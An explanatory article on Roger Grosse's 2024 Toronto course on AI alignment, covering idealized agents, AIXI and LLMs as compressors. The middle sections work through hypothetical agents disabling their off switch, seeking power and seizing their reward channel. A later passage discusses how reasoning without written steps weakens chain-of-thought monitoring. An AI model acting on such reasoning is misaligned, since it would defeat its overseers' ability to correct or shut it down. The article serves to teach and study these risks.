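# Roger Grosse's Graduate Course on AI Alignment at the University of Toronto

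## The course, its teacher and how it was taught

CSC2547, "Topics in Machine Learning: AI Alignment", was a graduate course at the University of Toronto on AI alignment, the field of research on how to get artificial intelligence to pursue what people actually want. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist there, taught it once, from January to April 2024. In the first half of the term, the class studied idealized models of very capable AI, which are imaginary agents simple enough that one can often prove how they would behave. In the second half, it studied safety techniques for large language models (LLMs), the neural networks that chatbots such as ChatGPT run on. An LLM learns to predict text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions.

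The subject of CSC2547 changes from one offering to the next, so the course number does little to identify this course. Its title in the University of Toronto's calendar entry, *CSC2547H*, is just "Current Topics in Machine Learning". Students discuss recent research papers, which may concern deep learning, efficiency, or the ethical and safety implications of the field. The university recommends at least one earlier course in machine learning.

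Grosse taught his version of the course in winter 2024. The logistics page from the University of Toronto (2024) is headed "Winter 2024", and Grosse lists the course under that term and lists no teaching for 2023. People sometimes date it to 2023, an easy mistake because the winter term belongs to the academic year 2023–24 and a similar seminar ran at Princeton in the autumn of 2023.

### From training dynamics to alignment

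Grosse is an associate professor at Toronto and a founding member of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the same city. He also works on the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Most of his research has been on training dynamics, meaning how a neural network's weights change as an algorithm fits them to data. Understanding that process can make training faster and help a network handle new data or estimate its own uncertainty. Grosse taught graduate courses on training dynamics in 2021 and 2022, and his next course was the one on alignment.

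The older work carries over into the newer more directly than one might expect. At Anthropic, Grosse works on training data attribution, which tries to find the training examples responsible for something a model does. If a chatbot pleads not to be switched off, for instance, it matters a good deal whether the plea echoes a few science fiction stories or comes from something more general. One standard tool is the influence function. Take a trained network with weights θ, some measurable output f(θ), and a training example z on which the network has loss L(z, θ). Now imagine giving z slightly more weight in training and letting the network settle again. To a first approximation the output changes at the rate

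−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the overall training loss. The two gradients record how the output and the loss on the example respond to small changes in the weights, and H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the loss. Nobody can invert H exactly for a network with billions of weights, so the difficulty lies in approximating it, and that is a problem about the geometry of training.

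Grosse and colleagues applied the method to LLMs in *Studying large language model generalization with influence functions* (2023). Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge, *Cambridge XAI MPhil L193 2025 Lecture5* (2025), present the method as a way to assign a training example's influence to particular layers of the network. The slides show the 500 most influential training sequences for a query, layer by layer, so that students can compare simple factual questions with abstract reasoning and role-play.

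Grosse's later plans focus more on safety. Schmidt Sciences' profile *Roger Grosse*, which accompanies a senior fellowship he received in 2024, describes a project on algorithms for safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Grosse wants to determine which properties of a model have changed after a stage of training. He also wants to find rare behaviours, such as carrying out a malign plan, or at least put an upper bound on their probability. Ordinary testing is likely to miss such rare behaviours. If a model misbehaves once in ten million runs, ten thousand independent test runs have about a 0.1% chance of catching it, yet a popular system would quickly exceed ten million runs.

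### The case for the course

Grosse began his case for the course by observing that AI research had mostly been about making things work. With capabilities advancing quickly, he thought researchers should ask, "what if we succeed?"

Grosse started with the harms that people already discussed. Companies that analyse the data of millions of consumers create privacy risks, and governments that use AI to make decisions about people face problems of bias. Image and text generators help to spread misinformation. Automation may put people out of work and concentrate economic power, and military AI contributes to arms races. He considered all of these serious, but thought that each follows directly from what the designers built the system to do, so someone who knows the intended use knows roughly where to look for the harm.

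Artificial general intelligence (AGI) weakens that connection. By AGI, Grosse meant a single system that can act competently across many different domains. This definition doesn't require human-level skill, and it treats AGI as a matter of degree. Grosse counted LLM-based chatbots as arguably a primitive example, so the new risks did not depend on a distant invention. They come from two properties.

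- Generality brings dangers in domains that the designers did not have in mind. A company that builds a general chatbot might not think to check whether it can help with biotechnology or cyberwarfare, or whether it can copy itself to other computers and keep running.
- Autonomy means that a system may pursue goals without human oversight. Grosse judged it plausible that systems developed within a few years of the course would have some capability of this kind.

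Together, he argued, these properties greatly enlarge the "attack surface", a term from computer security for all the places where something can go wrong.

Alignment becomes relevant with the second property. As AI systems behave less like tools and more like agents, the important question becomes whether their motivations match human values. Grosse used "alignment" to mean that match. The definition applies only if a system has motives. An idealized agent has an objective by definition, but an LLM has learned to continue text, and it is much less obvious which of its habits, if any, amount to pursuing a goal. Grosse told the students that how the concept applied to LLMs was "a little ambiguous" and that working it out was part of the job. He still thought people should either prepare for more autonomous systems or coordinate to prevent them until the world was ready.

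The definition also covers less than the argument that leads up to it. An obedient chatbot with no goals of its own can still be dangerous, because someone can exploit its generality to get weapons advice. One can call this a failure of alignment too, because a system with good values would have refused, but in practice the problem then looks much like ordinary security against a determined attacker. Grosse still included that problem in the course.

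Studying risks from systems that did not exist yet was harder. Grosse began with models that certainly differ from any real AI in crucial ways but allow precise statements. The main ones were optimal planners, which always pick the actions with the highest expected value for their objective, and universal induction, a method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter programs more weight. One can then relax an assumption and see whether the conclusion changes. How much one can learn about real systems this way depends on how many of the conclusions still hold when the assumptions are relaxed.

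### Lectures, papers and assignments

The class met on Mondays from 10:10 am to 1 pm, and Grosse held an office hour on Fridays. He reserved three hours for class in case discussion ran over, but did not expect to fill them every week.

The course combined lectures with seminars. Students presented papers and the class discussed them on topics where Grosse thought the published literature was already good, such as robustness and mechanistic interpretability (explaining a network's behaviour by its internal computations). He lectured on the other topics. The field had developed mostly outside universities, and many of its founding ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that newcomers could not easily absorb or evaluate. He preferred to assign papers of the kind that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, would publish, and he offered tips for reading other material. Most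 of the lecture topics had never been part of a course like this, and he thanked the students for being "the guinea pigs".

Students wrote two homeworks, presented a paper and completed a final project. Grosse warned that the work was unusual. A graduate course should teach how to do research in its area, but people were still settling the norms for alignment research. Judging the risks of a machine whose design is uncertain also takes skills that computer scientists do not normally practise.

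One of the lectures has its own page, *Timelines discussion Universal Induction and AIXI*. AIXI is an idealized agent that combines universal induction with optimal planning. The page has a short description of the argument, the slides (in a file numbered 06, on compression), and headings for scaling laws and supplemental readings. Grosse did not strictly separate theory and practice between the two halves of the term. This lecture belongs with the idealized models, but much of its description is about LLMs.

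The slides and course description are public, but students had to use Quercus, the University of Toronto's internal teaching platform, to see homework solutions. The course also had an optional online discussion forum.

### Other courses on the subject

As far as Grosse knew, this was the fifth time anyone had taught alignment as a regular course at a major university, and all but one of the others had appeared within the previous six months. The number depends on what counts as a regular course and a major university, but the timing looks right. Elad Hazan's list of courses, *Teaching*, includes an advanced seminar, "AI Safety & Alignment", at Princeton in fall 2023, on AI risks, alignment methods, interpretability and game-theoretic approaches.

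Later courses included one at Stanford University (2024), which Max Lamparth and colleagues taught in the fall of 2024. It concentrated on interpretability, robustness and evaluations, and had quizzes as well as a final project. Peter Henderson led another seminar at Princeton in the spring of 2025. The schedule in Princeton POLARIS Lab's *COS 598A* begins with an introduction and turns to adversarial misuse in the second week.

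By 2025, Grosse's course was one of the few that specialists could point to. When the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak asked for ideas for a new course that year, in *Call for suggestions*, two people, including Hazan, named Grosse's as a similar one. This is evidence of the course's reputation more than its influence, since Barak said he had never been able to teach from someone else's material.

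Barak also chose a different approach. One commenter wanted at least an overview of classical agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized reasoners, and in particular of how a weaker agent can trust a stronger one whose actions it cannot predict. Barak replied that such questions were close to his background in computational complexity but that he planned to keep the course "very empirical". In his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), he gives measurement a significant part and wants students to ask whether each safety problem and each remedy gets better or worse with scale. Barak and Grosse were both trying to reason about systems more capable than current ones. Grosse started from the limiting case and worked back, whereas Barak started from present systems and extrapolated. Neither approach seems clearly better to me, since a trend can break and a limiting case may never be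 close to anything people build.

Barak's course was also easier for outsiders to follow, because he posted all the lectures on YouTube and lecture notes on a blog. The head teaching assistant wrote *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* to help other universities set up similar courses.

Grosse's materials are still used as a reference. The Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026) describes "Mathematics for AI Safety", which Yevgeny Liokumovich of Toronto is teaching from September to December 2026. It lists Grosse's materials under lecture notes from similar courses, along with those of Barak and of Lionel Levine at Cornell. Liokumovich's ten weeks of topics, which he may change as the field develops, overlap unevenly with Grosse's outline.

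| Grosse, winter 2024 | Nearest topic in "Mathematics for AI Safety", autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Optimal planners | Week 10: utility theory, sequential decisions, power-seeking |
| Universal induction | None by name; week 2 covers learning theory |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on a reward function fitted to people's comparisons of outputs) | Week 3: stages of LLM training |
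| Robust harmlessness (refusing harmful help even when users try hard to get it) | Week 4: jailbreaks and adversarial attacks |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Weeks 5 and 6: geometry of neural activations and its applications |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided) | Week 8: debate, weaker evaluators for stronger systems |
| Social choice theory (rules for combining many people's preferences into one decision) | None; week 7 covers game theory between AI agents |

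About five of the ten weeks in Liokumovich's course cover material from the second half of Grosse's, and little more than one covers material from the first half. It is a little surprising that a mathematics course spends so little time on idealized agents, but real networks now raise mathematical problems too, and Liokumovich spends most of the early weeks on those. He also adds a week on formal verification and provable guarantees, which Grosse's outline didn't include, and leaves agency and decision theory until last, where Grosse began with them.

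## Optimal planning, universal induction and AIXI

Grosse's method in the first half of the course was to work out what an idealized agent would do and then "poke at the assumptions", as he put it in *About This Course*. A conclusion deserves more attention if it still holds for agents with limited abilities and muddled goals, because one that depends on perfect planning or unlimited computing power may not apply to real machines.

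### Planners and the off switch

An optimal planner has a utility function u, which gives every possible outcome a number. If action a leads to outcome o with probability P(o | a), the planner chooses the action with the largest expected utility,

Σ P(o | a) u(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes. When several decisions follow one another, the planner works backwards. It finds the best choice at the last step, uses the value of that choice as the value of reaching the step, and repeats this until it arrives at the present. The definition puts no limits on u, so the planner's goal can be anything.

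Grosse's outline mentions optimal planners but doesn't list the results he taught about them. Alignment researchers usually use them to show why a machine may resist shutdown whatever its goal. Suppose a robot's operators are about to switch it off. The robot can comply, which leads to the outcome Off, or disable the switch and then choose one of three other outcomes: fresh coffee, a clean floor or a roomful of paperclips. A planner that values coffee at 1 and everything else at 0 gets 0 from complying and 1 from disabling the switch. The same is true if it values only clean floors or only paperclips. The robot complies only if Off is its favourite outcome. If we know nothing about its goal and so treat the four outcomes alike, the chance that Off is its favourite is 1/4. If disabling the switch made 99 other outcomes available instead of three, the chance would fall to 1/100.

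This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as survival and resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes the claim precise. Tarsney draws an agent's utility function at random, from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, and identifies power with the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that the agent can bring about. If one option leaves available every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to take it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which a surviving agent could usually also get by doing nothing.

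Some resources may widen the range in every direction, in which case a random agent will almost surely want them and even take a risk to get them. The same reasoning can apply to the switch. If the robot values coffee at 1, Off at 0.5 and the scrapheap at 0, it will try to disable the switch as long as the chance of ending up on the scrapheap is below one half.

Tarsney also proved a limit on what one can predict this way. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in many such cases we can't use any ranking by power to predict what an agent with an unknown goal will do. The prediction is more useful for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

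The 1/4 above depends on the robot valuing outcomes. If it instead values particular sequences of its own commands, and after shutdown can still issue three different commands that do nothing, there are three sequences on each side and the chance of complying rises to 1/2. Alex Turner, who proved some of the best-known theorems about power-seeking, found that instrumental convergence disappears for utility functions of this kind. This isn't very reassuring, because an agent with a random utility function over its own actions would mostly move aimlessly, and nobody would want to build one.

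Whether the robot is certain of its goal matters more. Suppose it aims at whatever its operators want, and thinks its current plan has a 60% chance of being worth 1 to them and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If it waits, and the operators stop the plan exactly when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. If the operators misjudge plans with probability e, the value of waiting drops to 0.6 − e, and once they are wrong more than 40% of the time, the robot does better to act at once. In this approach, a machine learns its objective from human behaviour. *'Off-Switch Games' and Corrigibility*, the abstract of a Cambridge talk on Talks.cam, describes it as helpful in some cases. Researchers disagree about whether it can guarantee that a machine will always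 accept correction.

### Universal induction

An optimal planner needs probabilities, and in an unfamiliar world nobody can supply them. *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the slides for Hutter's own course, divides the problem of intelligence into decision theory, which covers how to act when the probabilities are known, and universal induction, which covers how to predict when they are not.

Universal induction needs a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

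K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }.

Here U is a universal machine, which can run any program, and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. A string of a million alternating 1s and 0s has a very short program, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. Hutter gives the example of the digits 14159265…, which look random. Someone who only counts frequencies will give each possible next digit a probability of about 1/10, but a short program that computes π predicts every digit correctly. No algorithm can calculate K(x) in general, because some shorter programs may run forever and no general method can tell which, so one can find a short program for x without being sure that it is the shortest.

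Ray Solomonoff's universal induction, which dates from the 1960s, gives each program p a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)) and adds up the weights:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

(Strictly, a program here includes only the bits the machine has read by the time it finishes printing x.) M(x) is also the probability that the machine will print x if its program is a sequence of coin flips, since a given string of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The predicted probability that y follows x is M(xy)/M(x).

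In a toy version with three hypotheses, "always 1" takes 3 bits, "fair coin" 4 bits and "alternate 1 and 0" 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The "fair coin" program copies random bits from its input to its output, so it uses one more bit for each bit it prints. After the data 111, "always 1" still has weight 1/8, or 16/128. "Fair coin" has weight 1/16 × 1/8 = 1/128, and "alternate" has weight 0 because it predicted 101. The posterior probability of "always 1" is therefore 16/17, and the next bit is 1 with probability 16/17 + 1/17 × 1/2 = 33/34.

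| Data so far | "Always 1" | "Fair coin" | "Alternate" | Chance that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| 11 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 0 | 17/18 |
| 111 | 16/17 | 1/17 | 0 | 33/34 |

The real method does the same thing with infinitely many programs.

### Prediction as compression

Grosse taught universal induction together with compression because the two are essentially equivalent. Given a predictor, one can build a code that uses about −log₂ P bits for an event the predictor gave probability P, so likelier events get shorter codes. If the predictor gives each correct bit a probability of 0.9, the code uses about 0.15 bits for each and can store a thousand of them in about 152. In the toy case, a fourth 1 would take 0.04 bits and a 0 would take about 5.1.

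A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. If it stores x in L(x) bits, one can treat 2^(−L(x)) as the probability of x and predict what comes next by dividing the probability of a longer string by that of its beginning. Better compression then means a higher probability for the observed data. This also explains why Solomonoff's method is so strong. M(x) includes the weight of every program, so its code for x exceeds the code from any computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program, however long x is.

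### AIXI

AIXI joins this method of prediction to optimal planning. At each step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. If the agent plans as far as step m, its action at step k is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · W(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ),

where W adds up 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q that output the percepts e₁…eₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ.

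The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program q is a complete hypothesis about the world, including how it produces rewards, and W is the total weight of the hypotheses that fit both the actual past and one imagined future. The term in square brackets is the total reward in that future. The sums average over what the world might do, and the maxima reflect the assumption that AIXI will choose well at every later step. The "arg max" selects the first action in the best plan.

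This rule makes AIXI explore without any extra term for curiosity. Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B either always gives 0, which a 5-bit program describes, or always gives 1, which a 6-bit program describes, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. With one step left, B has an expected reward of 1/3, so AIXI pulls A. With three steps left, pulling A throughout earns 1.5, while trying B once and then either staying with it or going back to A earns an expected 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1, or about 1.67. AIXI therefore tries B, because the information is worth the likely loss on the first pull.

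AIXI is optimal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored, explains that no agent gets a higher expected reward than AIXI across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI can still do badly in a particular environment. Hutter mentions a "Heaven and Hell" problem, in which the first action leads irreversibly to one place or the other, and an agent that has seen no evidence can only guess which action to take.

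### Two lessons for alignment

Grosse drew two lessons from AIXI. He called it a constructive proof of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A constructive proof shows that something exists by producing an example. If AIXI's reward is connected to a paperclip counter, it will pursue a high count as skillfully as it would otherwise work on curing diseases. Some of the programs in its mixture may model moral philosophers and predict very accurately what they would say about paperclips. That knowledge improves W but doesn't change the rewards in the square bracket.

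Someone who thinks real intelligence includes the ability to judge one's own goals will not accept AIXI as an example of real intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter leave that ability out of their definition, which measures an agent's intelligence by its average reward across computable environments. The proof therefore counts against the view that skill at prediction and planning must bring good goals. This is the version that matters for safety, since that skill is what would make a machine dangerous.

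His other lesson was that it's hard to give AIXI a goal directly, because its internal representations are opaque. Suppose its designers want it to make people happy. AIXI's model of the world is an enormous weighted collection of programs, none of which has a variable labelled "person". Two programs can predict the same percepts but represent people in entirely different ways, or one may have no separate representation of people at all. The designers would have to work out what corresponds to people in every program. In practice they would instead send a reward through an input channel whenever things seemed to be going well.

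However, AIXI may then take control of the channel. The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses how this could happen. In training, an agent cannot tell whether its reward comes from the operators' approval or from whatever number arrives on the channel, because the two always agree. For example, an agent might give each explanation a probability of one half and earn 0.8 per step from honest work, or 80 over 100 steps. One attempt to seize the channel earns 100 if the reward is the number. If the reward is approval, the agent wastes a step and goes back to work for 79.2. The average is 89.6, so the agent makes the attempt, for the same reason that it tried lever B. If the operators would respond to a failed attempt by shutting the agent down for good, the average falls to 50, and honest work is the better choice.

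This possibility partly undermines the first lesson. An AIXI that seizes control of its reward channel is maximizing its reward signal, not paperclips. One could have it calculate utility from its observations instead, but it might then prefer a device that feeds it false observations, which researchers call a delusion box. AIXI proves that great skill can serve any reward signal, but extending this to goals about the outside world requires a further argument. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) treats the two problems as separate sources of misalignment and proposes ways to remove each.

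### Where the idealization fails

AIXI cannot run on any computer. Computable approximations exist, and Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified poker from scratch. But Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. A real system also cannot search through every program, and the shortcuts it uses instead could make it behave in ways that AIXI would not.

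The choice of universal machine is a subtler problem. On a different machine, "always 1" might take 10 bits instead of 3. Its posterior after 111 would then be only 1/9, and it would need seven more 1s to get back to 16/17. For a predictor, a bad choice of machine matters less as data come in, but an agent may never get the data. If the machine in the lever problem needs so many bits to encode "B pays 1" that its probability is 1/1000, an agent with 100 steps left will never pull B, and so never find out that it was wrong.

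AIXI considers only computable worlds but is not computable itself, so it can't consider the possibility that the world contains another AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains. It also can't represent itself as part of the world. It can consider worlds in which reward stops forever after a hammer falls on a certain box, but it can't represent the fact that the box contains the computation choosing its actions. This makes AIXI an awkward model for arguments about shutdown, which concern that kind of event. According to Genewein and colleagues, newer theory addresses the problem with a class of environments that can contain other universal agents.

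### The dispute over power-seeking

The sharpest criticism of idealized planners came from someone who had proved theorems about them. In 2021, Turner and colleagues published a result about agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. In one example, an agent can enter the left room, enter the right room or shut down. The rooms contain several states, but once the agent shuts down, it stays shut down. Of all the ways to reassign the rewards among the states, at least as many favour entering a room as favour shutting down.

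In May 2023, before Grosse's course began, Turner added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post on the subject, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the theorems treat reward as the agent's goal. In actual training, an algorithm uses reward as a signal to adjust a network's weights, and the trained network may have a different goal or none in particular. Turner's later work dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour.

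The philosopher David Thorstad objects to inferring catastrophe from power-seeking theorems. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the models describe agents intelligent enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. The models also leave out the choices that designers would make. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) adds that a person won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something that is useful for their goals. Money would help Thorstad with many projects, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control.

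Thorstad also challenges the counting itself by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland. In the earlier robot example, splitting Off into 100 distinguishable dreams raises the chance that the robot's favourite outcome lies on the side of compliance from 1/4 to 100/103. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the dreams about equally, but that gives up the assumption that outcomes have independent, random values, which the original count also needs. This seems a serious problem for any argument that infers the probability of a bad goal from the number of possible goals.

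Thorstad's evidence about real systems is weaker. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. An answer in conversation shows that a model can recognise the moral problem, but it is poor evidence of what the model would do as an agent facing an obstacle in a long task.

Defenders of idealized models can concede much of this, because such models show what is possible, not what is likely. Possibility is enough for the orthogonality thesis, because a single example refutes the idea that any sufficiently capable machine would be kind. For shutdown, likelihood matters too. The planner shows that a competent agent can have a reason to resist shutdown without malice or a fear of death, which gives engineers something to test for. How often real systems will have that reason depends on the goals that training gives them,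 and Turner's 2021 model doesn't include training.

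## Whether large language models resemble universal induction

Grosse asked his students whether universal induction is a good model of "the limit of GPT-k for large k", meaning what OpenAI's GPT series would become if the company kept building bigger versions. If it is, results about ideal predictors apply at least roughly to future chatbots. The same session included a discussion of AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. One link between the two subjects is that, in Grosse's view, DeepMind arguably bet in its early days that compression and sequential decision-making are all one needs for AGI. LLMs had already made a lot of progress on compression. If the bet is right, a forecast depends on how much further compression can go and how hard sequential decision-making will be.

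### How a language model compresses text

An LLM reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to compress the text. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole text. A more probable text leaves a wider interval, so fewer binary digits are needed to specify a number inside it.

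*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates arithmetic coding with the string "AIXI". The model in the example gives A a probability of 0.45, which leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45. The letter I narrows it to 0.09–0.36, and the whole string is encoded as 0101010, which takes seven bits, compared with 32 in a plain text file. Anyone with the same model can retrace the intervals and recover the letters.

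Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, already makes an LLM a good compressor. During this stage, developers adjust the weights to reduce the loss, which is the average of −log₂ P(next token | earlier tokens). *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) points out that this is also the average number of bits the model needs to encode each token.

Delétang and colleagues, including Hutter, tested how general this ability is. They prepared a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, and gave the data to the models in 2,048-byte pieces, with the weights fixed. The table shows compressed size as a percentage of the original. The ordinary compressors in the first three rows could use the whole file.

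| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |

Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, did better still, compressing images to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. Its developers had trained it mainly on text, so it must have picked up much of the structure of each piece while processing it. This is the experiment's best evidence that large language models resemble universal induction. The small transformer, by contrast, more than doubled the size of the images and the speech.

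These figures leave out the size of the model. Llama 2's weights take up 14 gigabytes, and including them with the Wikipedia file makes the "compressed" version 1,408.9% of the original. Kolmogorov complexity counts the whole program, so this is arguably the fairer comparison. But a sender can avoid transmitting the weights. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure in which the sender sends the training code instead, and both sides start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes a batch of text with the current weights, the receiver decodes it, both train on it, and they repeat this until the text runs out. The total length is the training code plus the losses along the way, so the faster the network learns, the shorter the description of its data.

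### Scaling laws and timelines

A scaling law is an empirical formula for how the loss falls as developers use larger models and more data. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers fit the other constants to small training runs and extrapolate.

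Delétang and colleagues' small transformers give a rough example. With 200,000, 800,000 and 3.2 million parameters, they compressed Wikipedia to 30.9%, 21.7% and 17.0% of its original size. The curve 12.1 + 18.8 × (N/200,000)^(−0.48) fits these figures, but it has three free constants, so three points can't test it and the fit only illustrates the shape. Each fourfold increase in size roughly halves the part above 12.1, from 18.8 to 9.6 to 4.9, so a model with 12.8 million parameters should reach about 14.6%. Llama 2 reached 8.9%, which is below the curve's minimum of 12.1%. The small models trained on only 100 million bytes, so the 12.1 includes the data term B/D^β as well as E, and Llama 2 had far more data.

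Companies rarely publish such figures for their best models, but OpenAI did so in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes log-perplexity, another name for the loss, as a common measure of progress for the industry. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that scored 0.76.

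In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the data as evidence against the common belief that gains from pretraining had run out.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. However, the new trend is less than a year old and the test data come from OpenAI's own code, so extrapolating very far would be risky.

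### Four differences

A lower loss on ordinary material doesn't settle Grosse's question, because two predictors can agree on familiar text and diverge on strange text. Theory does offer a reason to expect some resemblance. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, explore the hypothesis that transformers, the networks behind LLMs, approximate the ideal method. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* suggests how this might happen. A random string of bits is 32 times as likely to begin with a given 5-bit program as with a given 10-bit one, and simple solutions may likewise fill more of a neural network's space of possible weights. The argument requires that the network can act as a passable general-purpose computer, and some of the differences Grosse identifies give reasons to doubt that it can.

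His first difference was that LLMs have a lot of background knowledge. Solomonoff's predictor starts with only a preference for short programs. Given just the words "The capital of France is", it has no basis for predicting "Paris", which an LLM does easily. One could describe this as a choice of universal machine, since programs about people are short in a programming language with a large library of human facts. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on data from universal Turing machines to bring them closer to Solomonoff's starting point. Commercial developers have kept to human text, and their models now have much more background knowledge than they did in 2024. This knowledge makes it easier to give a goal to an LLM than to AIXI, since a user can ask an LLM to help a person and it will usually respond sensibly.

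Limited sequential depth means that an LLM can do only so many steps in a row before it produces a token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* estimates that a pass through GPT-3 involves about 400 serial operations. A program in Solomonoff's mixture can run for as long as it needs to. For example, a tiny program can square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by some large N, and repeat this a million times, but nobody knows a general shortcut that would fit this computation into 400 steps.

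Written reasoning has removed much of this limit. A model can read back the intermediate steps it writes, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning allow a chain of up to about four million operations at GPT-3's depth. In mid-2023, OpenAI saw its first convincing results from training models to reason this way, Pachocki recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026), but it released its first reasoning model only after Grosse's course had ended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the current method, in which models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Yet overfeed.news reports from Pachocki's post that such reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. The limit therefore still applies to the LLM as a compressor, even though it can now solve much longer problems.

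Models have also become better at reasoning without writing anything down. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that this ability improves as the loss falls and with some changes of architecture. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the correlation with loss. Greater depth is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because Pachocki has said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The models apparently do more with a similar number of internal steps. This makes them more capable but can make them harder to monitor, because developers rely on the written reasoning to see what a model is doing.

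Grosse's third difference was the lack of weight sharing. In a program, "repeat this step 50 times" takes hardly more code than the step itself. A standard transformer has separate weights in every layer, so to repeat a step within one pass it has to learn the step again in each layer. Iterative computations therefore take many parameters to express, even when the model has enough layers for them.

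Some newer models do share weights, including the "looped" transformers Raschka describes, an idea that dates from at least 2018. The open model Nanbeige4.2-3B passes each token through the same 22 blocks of layers twice, giving it the depth of 44 blocks with the weights of 22. The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a similar design. OpenAI has not confirmed this, though Raschka thinks it highly likely. He also cites an estimate that looping reaches the same loss with 6.8% to 18% less training compute. These loops still repeat very few times compared with a program's. One research model with 3.5 billion parameters trained with an average of 32 loops, but the experiments behind the compute estimate, which went up to about 54 billion parameters, ran the repeated blocks only twice. Written reasoning may matter more here as well, because the model applies the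 same weights again for every token it writes.

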